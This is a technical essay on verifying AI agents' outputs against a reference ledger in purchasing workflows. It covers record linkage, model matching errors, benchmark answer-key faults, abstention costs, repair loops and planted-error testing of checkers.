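When several entries fit, the program doesn't always have to choose between them. Let C be the set of values in those entries and v the agent's value. The verdict is

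match, if C is not empty and every value in C equals v

mismatch, if C is not empty and no value in C equals v

abstain, in all other cases

With the two pump prices, 1,480.00 euros is a mismatch whichever line the agent meant, while the program abstains on 1,550.00. A more lenient program might accept any value that equals one of the candidates, but it would then let through an overpayment of 250 euros if the agent had put the price of 1,550.00 on the line with five pumps.

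The same reasoning applies to an unclear request. The ledger contains the old invoice address but no record of whether the employee wanted to change it. The program can list the permitted changes for each reading of the request. If the agent also turned on automatic renewal, its work fails under both readings. If it changed only the two addresses, the verdict depends on what the employee meant.

### The Fellegi-Sunter method

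Suppose an invoice arrives from Hartmann Pumpen GmbH with a Göttingen postcode, but the supplier register lists a Hanover one. The sender could be the registered supplier after a move or a different company with the same name. Statisticians use the term "record linkage" for deciding whether two records refer to the same entity. The standard method comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969).

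They compare two records field by field and estimate two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees if both records describe the same company. It falls below 1 because of typing errors, changes of name and moves. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the companies are different. Each field then contributes a weight:

agreement: log₂(m / u)

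disagreement: log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Suppose m is 0.90 and u is 0.01 for the name, and m is 0.95 and u is 0.02 for the postcode. The agreeing name contributes log₂(0.90 / 0.01) = 6.49 and the differing postcode contributes log₂(0.05 / 0.98) = −4.29, for a total of 2.20.

The program compares the total with two thresholds, here 0 and 8. It links the records if the total is above 8, keeps them apart if it is below 0, and otherwise sends them to a person, as it does with the Göttingen invoice. The table shows all four outcomes and how often each would occur.

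| Name | Postcode | Total weight | Decision | Pairs from the same company | Pairs from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 12.06 | link | 85.5% | 0.02% |
| agrees | differs | 2.20 | person | 4.5% | 0.98% |
| differs | agrees | 2.26 | person | 9.5% | 1.98% |
| differs | differs | −7.60 | keep apart | 0.5% | 97.02% |

The middle band keeps both kinds of error rare. If the program linked every pair scoring above 0, it would wrongly link 2.98% of pairs from different companies instead of 0.02%. If it treated every pair scoring below 8 as different companies, it would miss 14.5% of pairs from the same company instead of 0.5%. Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any two error rates a user accepts.

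The weights can also reflect how common a value is, so that agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one, which is more likely to be a coincidence. A missing field contributes nothing, so an invoice with the right name and no postcode would score 6.49 and go to a person. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) adds that the thresholds should change with the pattern of missing fields.

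A high weight does not guarantee a high probability. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation of a free record-linkage package, explains that users must first add the logarithm of the prior odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that two records match before anyone compares them. If the invoice comes from one of 1,000 registered suppliers, p for any one of them is 0.001 and the prior term is −9.96. A supplier whose name and postcode both agree then has a total of 2.10, or a probability of only 81%, because each of the 999 wrong suppliers has a 0.02% chance of agreeing on both fields, which adds up to about 0.2 false links per search. A threshold of 8 may be fine for checking one suspected pair but too low for searching a whole register.

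Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent. Among records of different companies, agreement on the name must not make agreement on the postcode more likely, and among records of the same company, an error in one field must not make an error in the other more likely. Company groups break the first condition, since sister companies often share a name and a building. Suppose the program compares only the word "Hartmann", and half of the different companies that agree on it also share a postcode. Both fields would then agree for 0.5% of pairs from different companies, instead of the 0.02% expected if the fields were independent. The correct weight would be log₂(0.855 / 0.005) = 7.42, which is in the middle band. A program that adds the separate weights still gets 12.06 and links the records.

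Despite this weakness, people still use the method. The publication Real World Data Science (2023) reports that Splink has been used to match companies, financial transactions and court cases. If the invoice carries a registration number, though, a company should compare that first. A perfect identifier has an m of 1 and a u of 0, so the company would not need any weights to decide whether the records match.

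### Language models as matchers

A language model can compare company records without anyone estimating m and u. It may match an abbreviation or a translated name that a simple comparison would miss. However, its threshold for a match can change with the amount of information in the prompt.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested this on records of suppliers to French public bodies, using official registration numbers as the answer key. They showed a model one to 16 verified records of a company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. The new record came either from that company or from one with a similar name. The models never saw the registration numbers.

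Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of the records from other companies with one verified record and 36.8% with 16. This error rate rose by between 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points across six open models, by 24.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22.0 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The models also found more of the true matches, with Qwen2.5-32B rising from 18.4% to 87.6%. But this was mostly because they answered yes more often, and only a little because they got better at telling companies apart. When the researchers raised the threshold for 16 records until false matches were as rare as with one, Qwen2.5-32B found fewer true matches than it had with a single record, and only one of the six open models clearly gained. Prompt length was not the cause, since repeating one record 16 times slightly lowered false matches for five of the six.

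After one wrong merge, models were more likely to accept another record from the same wrong company. Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from another company, then showed the model a second record from that company. Qwen3-32B accepted the second record in 64.9% of cases, compared with 33.0% when all four verified records were right. Acceptance rose in every open model.

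The researchers deliberately made these cases hard by choosing the most similar names they could find and only companies with at least 17 records, while 88% of the companies in their data have just one. The effect was absent on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single record with its full address was enough to identify the company, but adding street addresses to the French records did not remove it. In a test on groups of easily confused companies, choosing the threshold from labelled examples raised the share of true matches found by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 for five models, with no detectable loss of precision.

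If a company gives a model every alias in its ledger for Hartmann Pumpen and asks whether a new name belongs with them, each added alias may make a false match more likely. Ordinary code that checks whether the new name exactly matches an alias doesn't have this problem.

A larger model won't necessarily help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained record-matching models on nine datasets in 1,215 runs. Larger models did not consistently match records better, and they relied more on shortcuts when the test data differed from the training data. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial models.

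### Errors in the reference

A wrong ledger entry raises no visible doubt, unlike a question of identity. The closest evidence on how common such errors are comes from the answer keys of AI benchmarks, which serve the same purpose as a ledger.

BIRD is a widely used benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Each question has a reference query written by people, and a system's query counts as correct if it returns the same result. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked these references. An AI agent first tested each reference query against the database and reported possible faults. Human experts then decided which faults were real, looked for similar ones in other questions and included errors found in an earlier audit. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD, and in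 76 of 121 (62.8%) in another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow.

The table shows the causes in BIRD. Some questions had more than one.

| Cause | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the data | 152 | An event's budget is spread over several rows, but the query does not add them up |
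| The writer had the subject wrong | 28 | The writer took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | A "doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables |

The most common cause, misreading the data, can also introduce errors into a ledger. If someone enters an order's price from a column of list prices, the entry is wrong even if they copy every digit correctly.

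To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, of which 48 needed changes, and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Correcting the reference query alone changed the grade on 12 of its answers from wrong to right. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Two of its answers had passed only because they counted duplicates, as the answer key mistakenly did. A wrong ledger entry can therefore flag an agent that is right or pass one that repeats the error.

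Careful review does not remove all such errors. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from BIRD's full development set by hand and found that 68 (34%) had wrong references. BIRD's maintainers had meanwhile reviewed the set manually and published an update, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes another re-check of the same set, which led to corrections in 412 questions. Other audits of BIRD and its predecessor Spider report error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define an error differently. Counting ambiguous questions as errors makes a noticeable difference to the rate.

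These percentages don't carry over to a purchasing ledger. Writing a reference query requires interpreting a question and a database, which is much harder than copying 12,480.00 from a signed order. But even a low ledger error rate matters if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the agent and the ledger each get 1% of values wrong, independently. The ledger is then at fault in about half of the mismatches. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1% and the ledger's stays the same, the ledger is at fault in about 91% of them. Checking the ledger's entry first therefore makes more sense as the agent improves.

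A company can also use disagreement to look for bad entries. SALUS, the auditing program from Zhou and colleagues, has four language models answer each BIRD question independently, then considers where they disagree with the answer key, along with other signs of error. On 298 questions that people had labelled, it found 127 of 134 faulty queries and all 14 ambiguous questions. It was weakest on contradictory data, where it found four of seven errors. One of these questions is how many posts people created on a certain day, and two tables give different counts. All four models query the same flawed data, so they may agree with each other and with the key. Several agents that read the same outdated supplier register would likewise agree on an outdated bank account. On the random sample, about one in five of the program's warnings was false, so a person still has to decide whether a flagged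 entry is wrong.

### Unclear requests and references

Some uncertainty starts before the agent produces any value, because a message leaves something out. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in systems where several agents pass work to each other. They went through 824 logs and sorted the errors in the agents' messages into four types:

| Type | Share | Example with order 1187 |
|---|---|---|
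| Signal corruption | 36.8% | An agent passes on 12,840.00 euros as the amount |
| Data gap | 29.1% | A message omits that only the delivery address should change |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | "The Hartmann order" means 1187 to one agent and 1178 to the next |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | An agent that writes emails has to calculate a discount |

A ledger comparison works well for signal corruption, where the message contains a wrong value. It helps less with data gaps and referential drift, which together account for more of the errors (56.4%). A data gap may leave no value to compare. In referential drift, every value can be correct but belong to the wrong order, so the check takes the order number from the original request.

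AgentAsk is a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a short question, and whom to ask. To discourage needless questions, its training gives a reward of 1 for a question that settles the matter, −1 if AgentAsk has to ask again, and 0 for not asking. It also applies a penalty that grows with the number of recent questions beyond the first, and adds a further reward if the whole task succeeds. On five benchmarks, AgentAsk improved accuracy by up to 4.69%, with less than 10% added time and cost.

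Both the gain and the overhead are modest. However, AgentAsk asks other agents its questions, and if the employee never mentioned the invoice address, no agent can determine whether it should change. An agent might answer anyway, and its guess would then look like a clarification. When the question is about what someone wanted, the system has to ask that person.

In many offices, facts are spread over messages, notes and several versions of a report. In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated such records for 30 projects, with corrections that reached only some documents. They asked ten models 1,613 questions about the records. For each question, a search program first picked out 10 or 50 of the 7,140 records. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of the models.

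| Question type | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 / 50 records | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 10 / 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Sources contradict each other | 36.3% / 55.2% | 28.8% / 46.7% |
| The value changed over time | 32.5% / 56.1% | 30.2% / 54.2% |
| The records contain no answer | 65.5% / 72.4% | 87.4% / 74.7% |
| All questions | 52.6% / 68.0% | 47.6% / 63.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was better at answering questions, but with 10 records Gemini 3.8 Flash was much better at recognising that no answer existed. Giving Gemini more records reduced that advantage. Only 87 questions had no answer, and Gemini's drop amounts to 11 of them, but it suggests that extra records can lead a model to give an answer they don't support.

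The low scores on conflicts are partly due to the search program, which found only 41.3% of the records needed to answer when it returned 10 records and 57.0% when it returned 50. If the search missed the right record, an answer stating that it was missing would presumably still have lost the point. The records are also simulated, and language models wrote and graded much of the test.

Some failures occurred even though the evidence was available. In one project, a deadline moved from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00. A model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the deadline before the change, it gave the new one again, although the records still contained the old one. Once someone has entered both deadlines, a ledger that stores each value with its dates makes this a simple lookup. In another case, a count of interviews appeared as 43, 34 and 32 in different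 places, and a newly added row had its own value of 23. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34. A ledger could store these numbers in separate slots, but a program would still have to work out which slot the question referred to.

### Abstention as a policy

The case for abstaining is that a forced verdict hides the doubt from the payment clerk. If the program links the Göttingen invoice to the registered supplier, the clerk sees an ordinary match and has no reason to look at the postcode. If it reports a mismatch, the clerk may reject a genuine invoice. If it abstains and gives its reason ("name agrees, postcode differs"), the clerk knows what to check and may be able to settle the question with one telephone call.

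The main objection to abstaining is the work it creates. Fellegi and Sunter acknowledged that undecided pairs require "expensive manual linkage operations", and that if such pairs are not rare, the whole process is "of doubtful utility". If the program abstains on 3% of values, independently of each other, a person must review about 14% of orders with five fields and about 46% of orders with twenty.

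People can't always settle the question either. The two doctoral students who labelled BIRD questions for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them before discussing the rest with their professors. A clerk with a long queue may not have time to study each question as they did.

Abstention can also become the usual answer because it is safe for whoever builds the program. A checker that always abstains never passes a wrong value and never rejects a correct one. It is also useless. To prevent this, a company has to treat an abstention as a cost and compare it with the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability that a value is correct, L the loss from accepting a wrong one and R the cost of a review, accepting the value is cheaper than a review when

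(1 − p) × L < R

If a wrong amount would cost 360 euros and a review costs 5 euros, the program should accept an amount without review only when p, the probability that it is correct, is above 98.6%. A wrong contact name on an internal note might cost 10 euros, so p only has to exceed 50%. One threshold for all fields would send too many trivial doubts to people or let too many expensive errors through. The calculation requires an accurate estimate of p, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for error rates measured on past cases.

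Many abstentions are avoidable because the same doubts recur. If the pump price field is defined as the contract price, nobody has to ask again whether it means the list price. Requiring a line number makes it clear which line is meant when there are two for the same pump. A form for address changes can ask, before the agent starts, whether the invoice address should change too.

A person's answer can also go into the ledger as a new entry, with the person as its source. This saves the next reviewer from repeating the work, but it also makes a hasty decision permanent. If a clerk wrongly confirms that the Göttingen company is the registered supplier, that company's name and postcode become trusted values, and its next invoice passes without review. An entry that determines where money goes should require a matching registration number, even if the names look alike.

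## Acting on a mismatch and measuring the check

A mismatch shows that the agent's value and the ledger's entry differ, but not which is wrong. The program must still handle the order, whether by blocking it, restoring the ledger's value, returning the error to the model or asking a person.

| Response | If the agent's output is wrong | If the ledger is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The error stays out of the purchasing database, but the order waits | A correct order waits until someone corrects the ledger |
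| Restore the ledger's value | The order is right at once, at almost no cost | A wrong value replaces the correct one and the order goes ahead |
| Return the error to the model | Another model call may fix the error, or may not | The model may adopt the ledger's wrong value, and the order then passes |
| Ask a person | The company pays for a review | The company pays for a review, but the person can also correct the ledger |

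Blocking suits payments, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than one sent to the wrong account. In OrderBench, too, the dangerous error was accepting an order that the restaurant should have refused. But an outdated bank account in the ledger would block every payment to that supplier, so repeated blocks on one slot are a reason to check that entry. Asking a person is the only response that can correct the ledger, but it takes the most staff time, and a clerk who sees mostly false alarms may start to approve orders without reading them.

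### How restoration can erase an update

Restoring the ledger's value would automatically change the 12,840.00 euros in order 1187 back to 12,480.00. *Dittany* (2026), a framework for repairing multi-agent systems, does something similar for calculated values. It looks up the formula and source values, recalculates the result and corrects the field.

A legitimate update also produces a mismatch. Suppose Hartmann Pumpen changes its bank and the finance department confirms the new account by telephone, but nobody updates the ledger. The agent reads the confirmation and enters the new account number. The program finds a mismatch and restores the old number, so the payment goes to a closed account. Restoring the old number also removes the only sign that the ledger entry is out of date, because the next check finds a match.

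Timing can have the same effect. If the program checks order 1187 before the employee's request is in the ledger, it replaces Hafenweg 18 with Lindenweg 4 and undoes the only intentional change.

Automatically restoring the ledger's value is safest for values that the agent only had to copy and that rarely change, such as the amount in a signed order. The program should record the value it replaced so that someone can reverse the change. If a bank account number doesn't match, the program shouldn't choose between the two values by itself, since the new number could be a real update, a mistake or fraud.

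### Returning the error to the model

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, describes how to send an error back to the model. The program classifies the failure, then asks again with a prompt that states the failure and includes the faulty reply. If the model repeats itself or reaches the limit on attempts, the program passes the case to a person or a stronger model. Asking again without new information is pointless if the model's randomness is switched off, because the same input produces the same reply.

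Studies disagree about how much detail the error message should contain. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), models playing a text game recovered much better when the message gave the location of the error, the rejected command and the permitted alternatives. Giving the location without the alternatives wasn't enough. But in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), messages that gave only the location worked at least as well as more specific hints, even though 26 of the 55 specific hints contained the correct total. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can recalculate a total but can't work out which commands a game will accept. In the second study, plain retries fixed 16% of failures, so a repair method should be measured by how many more failures it fixes than plain retries do.

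When a copied amount is wrong, the most informative error message would be "the ledger has 12,480.00", but a program that can write this message can also insert the figure itself. Returning the error to the model makes more sense when the correction requires rewriting, as with a wrong figure in the middle of an email. The program then has to check the whole text again, because the model may change or drop something else, as Llama and Sonnet did when VerityGate's repair pass shortened their explanations.

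If the alarm is false, the loop can make a correct output wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes how this can happen with AI-written plans. The checker rejects a valid plan, the repair damages it, and the checker accepts the damaged version.

### Coverage, recall, false-alarm rate and precision

Four measures describe how well a check works:

coverage = values with a ledger entry / all values in the output

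recall = altered values reported / altered values checked

false-alarm rate = correct values reported / correct values checked

precision = altered values reported / all values reported

"Altered" here means wrongly altered, so the requested new address doesn't count. Values on which the program abstains belong in a separate count.

Suppose a company checks 200,000 fields in a year, and agents have altered 400 of them. With a recall of 95%, the check finds 380 of the altered fields. The other 199,600 fields are correct, but even a small false-alarm rate would flag many of them. The table compares two false-alarm rates, using the cost of 5 euros per review from the earlier example.

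| | False-alarm rate 0.5% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Altered fields reported | 380 | 380 |
| Correct fields reported | 998 | 100 |
| Precision | 28% | 79% |
| Review cost per error found | about 18.10 euros | about 6.30 euros |

At the higher rate, nearly three out of four alarms are false, even though the check passes 99.5% of correct fields. If the agents improve and alter only 40 fields, the same check catches 38 of them and still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision falls below 4%. A company with a good agent therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, which is a strong reason to spend time on canonical forms and the ledger's accuracy.

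The 400 altered fields include only those with a ledger entry. If they are 80% of all altered fields, there are 500 in total, and the check catches 380 of them, or 76%. The company can't infer this 80% from the ledger's overall coverage, because entries may be missing mainly for new suppliers and unusual orders, where agents may also make more mistakes.

Precision can also mislead when a language model does the checking. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models' false-alarm rate fell by up to 11.5 percentage points when the conversation already contained a completed audit and repair of a different item. The models had become more lenient, and the study detected no improvement in their ability to tell correct items from incorrect ones. Someone who looked only at the flagged items would mistake this leniency for better checking.

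### When repairs do more harm than good

The number of false alarms determines whether it helps to return every alarm to the model. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a formula for this. Let p be the share of items that were correct before the model revised them, c the share of wrong items it corrects and d the share of correct items it damages. The revision helps overall only if

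c > d × p / (1 − p)

In the example, 998 of the 1,378 alarms are on correct fields, so p is 0.72 and c has to be more than 2.6 times d. If the model changes 30% of the correct values it receives, it must fix at least 79% of the wrong ones to break even. At the lower false-alarm rate, p is 0.21, and fixing 8% of the wrong values is enough.

Reitich applies the same accounting to published results for GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. When the model reviewed its own answers without being told which were wrong, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. When the experimenters sent back only the wrong answers, the number rose to 195. The second result depends on an answer key with no errors, and few ledgers are that accurate.

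Automatic restoration always sets c to 1, but the damage depends on what caused the false alarms. If all 998 came from differences in format, restoration would write the same values in another form and do no harm. If all came from stale entries, it would fix 380 fields and break 998. A company should therefore find out what causes its false alarms before turning restoration on.

### Measuring recall with planted errors

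A company can count the alarms it receives, but not the errors its check misses. To estimate recall, it can plant errors in output that people have already verified, much as Kaya and colleagues applied scripted mistakes to databases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy a set of verified outputs and keep the originals.
2. Change one value in each copy and record the change. The changes should resemble real errors, such as swapped digits, a missing letter, a reversed setting or the name of another registered supplier.
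3. Confirm that each change makes the output wrong. Writing 12480 for 12,480.00 doesn't.
4. Run the check on the copies to measure recall and on the originals to measure the false-alarm rate.

A useful question for the third step comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), where human annotators judged whether the altered answer would mislead someone who had never seen the original. They could mark a case as borderline.

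The sample has to be large enough. If a check finds 95 of 100 planted errors, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far more cases because the rate is so low. A check would have to pass about 6,000 correct fields without a false alarm to establish with reasonable confidence that its rate is below 0.05%.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The person who plants them tends to choose errors that come to mind easily, and the developer has probably written rules for the same ones. A planted error also always differs from the ledger, provided the ledger is right about the original value, while a natural error may match the ledger if the agent and the ledger share an outdated source. A test that plants errors only in fields with ledger entries also doesn't measure coverage.

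Natural errors are available wherever an agent has worked on cases with known answers. In *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 1,357 pizza orders, and 88.2% of its order tickets matched the answer key exactly. About 160 tickets were therefore wrong without anyone planting an error. One looks fine but leaves out the customer's coke. A company could collect such cases from its own trial runs and use them alongside planted errors, after removing any that a schema check already rejects.

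### FinVerBench

Planted errors also let researchers compare checkers. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) plants them in the annual accounts of 43 large US companies, taken from XBRL filings. Each faulty set of accounts contains one altered figure, which in most cases is between 0.5% and 20% too high or too low. The checker has no ledger to consult, so it must decide whether the accounts are consistent by looking for figures that don't fit together, such as a net income that differs between two statements.

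Fourteen language models each judged 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 faulty ones. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a program that tests 15 accounting rules.

| Checker | Errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
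| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models raised false alarms on at least 95% of the correct accounts. Seven of those nine rejected every account, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they can detect errors. GPT-4.1 still had a precision of 60%, but only because 59% of the accounts in the test were faulty. At the error rate in the purchasing example, 400 in 200,000, it would raise about 480 alarms for every real error.

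The models' arithmetic was mostly correct. Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 concerned real differences that were not errors. In Cisco's accounts, for example, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and objected that this didn't match the stated total current assets of $35.0 billion. The remaining $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified accounts didn't list. The prompt probably contributed, because it told models to check simplified sums without warning that some lines might be missing. Panda wrote a prompt with such a warning but did not report results for it.

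The fixed rules have the same problem when they go beyond what the data can support. Extending them from 15 to 30 relations raised detection to 100% on the full set of about 1,900 planted errors, but also raised false alarms to 100%. *ORSMT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among checkers of AI-written optimisation programs. One checker flagged 1,656 of 1,905 faulty cases but also 4,576 of 7,867 sound ones, while another flagged only 29 sound cases but found 181 faulty ones.

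Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on how Panda planted the errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out among whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures like the others, the model detected 79.0% of errors instead of 100% and still raised no false alarms. Because the test included only 43 correct sets of accounts, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every correct set, so a company can't assume that a newer version of a model will be a better checker.

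A ledger comparison is a different and easier task, because the program has the right figure in front of it.

### Letting code insert the value

An alternative to checking the values is to stop the model from writing them. The model can write a placeholder, such as "amount of order 1187", and ordinary code can replace it with 12,480.00 from the ledger.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested symbolic references in summaries of basketball games. Where a sentence needed a figure, the model wrote the name of a field in the match statistics, and a program replaced the name with the field's value. The researchers checked 20 summaries per model and found that 99.8% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5% of GPT-4's named the right field. Searching for each figure's source after the text was finished identified the right field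 less than half the time. Some references named a field that didn't exist, so the text showed "undefined". This is better than a plausible wrong number because a reader notices it.

Agents can carry values between steps in the same way. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a tool call can refer to the result of an earlier call, and the program that runs the calls fills in the value. This would keep a shopping basket's identifier intact, for instance. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) goes further and lets the model work with data objects in a running program, so values need not pass through the model's text.

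A milder version lets the model write the number but checks it before display. Solatorio (2025) of the World Bank proposes a protocol for this in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. The model attaches each number to a record in a trusted data set, and the display software marks the number as verified only if the two agree. If the record gives the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.7%, an attached 5.7 gets the mark, but an unattached 5.7 doesn't, even though it is correct. Because the software adds the mark, the model can't fake it by writing "verified". The matching rule can vary by use, such as exact equality for drug doses and rounding for growth rates. More numbers go unmarked if the rules are stricter or if the model often fails to attach numbers to records.

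### PatchWrite's line edits

When the model has to change a text, another form of prevention is to limit how much it can rewrite. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, does this for scientific papers written in LaTeX, a language that a program compiles into a finished PDF. The model sees the paper with numbered lines and may replace one block of at most 40 lines. The program accepts the edit only if it passes two tests:

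1. The paper compiles without a serious error. The program reads the compiler's log, because the compiler often produces a PDF even after an error.
2. Every citation is already in the paper or its bibliography, and every experimental number is in the log of the experiments.

If either test fails, the program restores the last good version.

In a scripted test, Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short papers, 192 cases in all. Rewriting a whole section repaired the fault every time but also changed "12 layers" to "16 layers" in an unrelated sentence. Line edits repaired the fault every time and left that sentence alone. Yang wrote both sets of repairs in advance, including the change to 16, so these figures don't measure how often models cause such damage. They do show that a successful compilation can't reveal an unintended change of this kind.

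In the more informative test, real models proposed the edits. The program accepted 75% of Qwen3.7-plus's proposals. In every rejected proposal, the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into inactive comments, the program accepted all 192 edits. But only 84.9% of them passed the strict test of whether the fault was gone, compared with 93.75% of the edits accepted before the change. Most of the shortfall came from faulty commands that were now inactive but still in the file. Kimi K2.6, tested with the revised instructions, had 87.5% of its edits accepted, and 91.1% of those repaired the fault.

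Neither model got an unknown citation or number past the second test, but a known one can still be wrong. In one case, Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence, and the program accepted it. The program would also accept an accuracy score swapped with the baseline score, since both numbers are in the log. It rejects a true number if that number is missing from the log. In records from Solus, the writing platform that uses PatchWrite and employs Yang, 45 of 157 checks found table numbers that were missing from the log. The records don't show how many of those numbers were false.

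PatchWrite's fallback is also a weak point. If the model proposes no acceptable edit, the system rewrites the whole section, which brings back the risk that line edits were supposed to remove. For a purchase order, it would be safer to block the change.

### What prevention leaves undone

Code can copy a value accurately but from the wrong slot. If an employee asks about order 1187 and the agent names the amount of order 1178, only a comparison that takes the order number from the employee's request will catch the mistake.

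The model can also write something false around a correct number. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in reports on clinical trials. In one condition, the model chose which results to report and code inserted the values into a template. Of 120 reports, 17 reversed the direction of the result, for example by describing an increase as a decrease. Without a template, 14 did, so inserting the values by code did not visibly reduce these errors.

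The researchers' own method leaves less to the model, which writes only the connecting sentences after code has set each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength of wording. None of those 120 reports reversed a result. The method also made reports on brain scans more consistent. When the researchers repeated a report on the same data, the numbers reported overlapped by 98.5%, compared with 61.1% when the model chose what went into the template. Much of this follows from the design, since the model had few decisions left to get wrong. Consistent reports can also repeat the same mistake every time, and Fan and colleagues note that errors in the underlying analysis pass into the text.

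A value can also change after the code has inserted it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* showed that the programs between an agent and its tool can alter an argument. Only a comparison with the stored result would detect such a change.

Insertion, like automatic restoration, can also spread errors from the ledger. If the ledger has an outdated bank account, the code inserts it into every payment without causing a mismatch. For values that change outside the company's control, it is therefore worth having the agent report what the incoming document contains, even if code fills in the payment.
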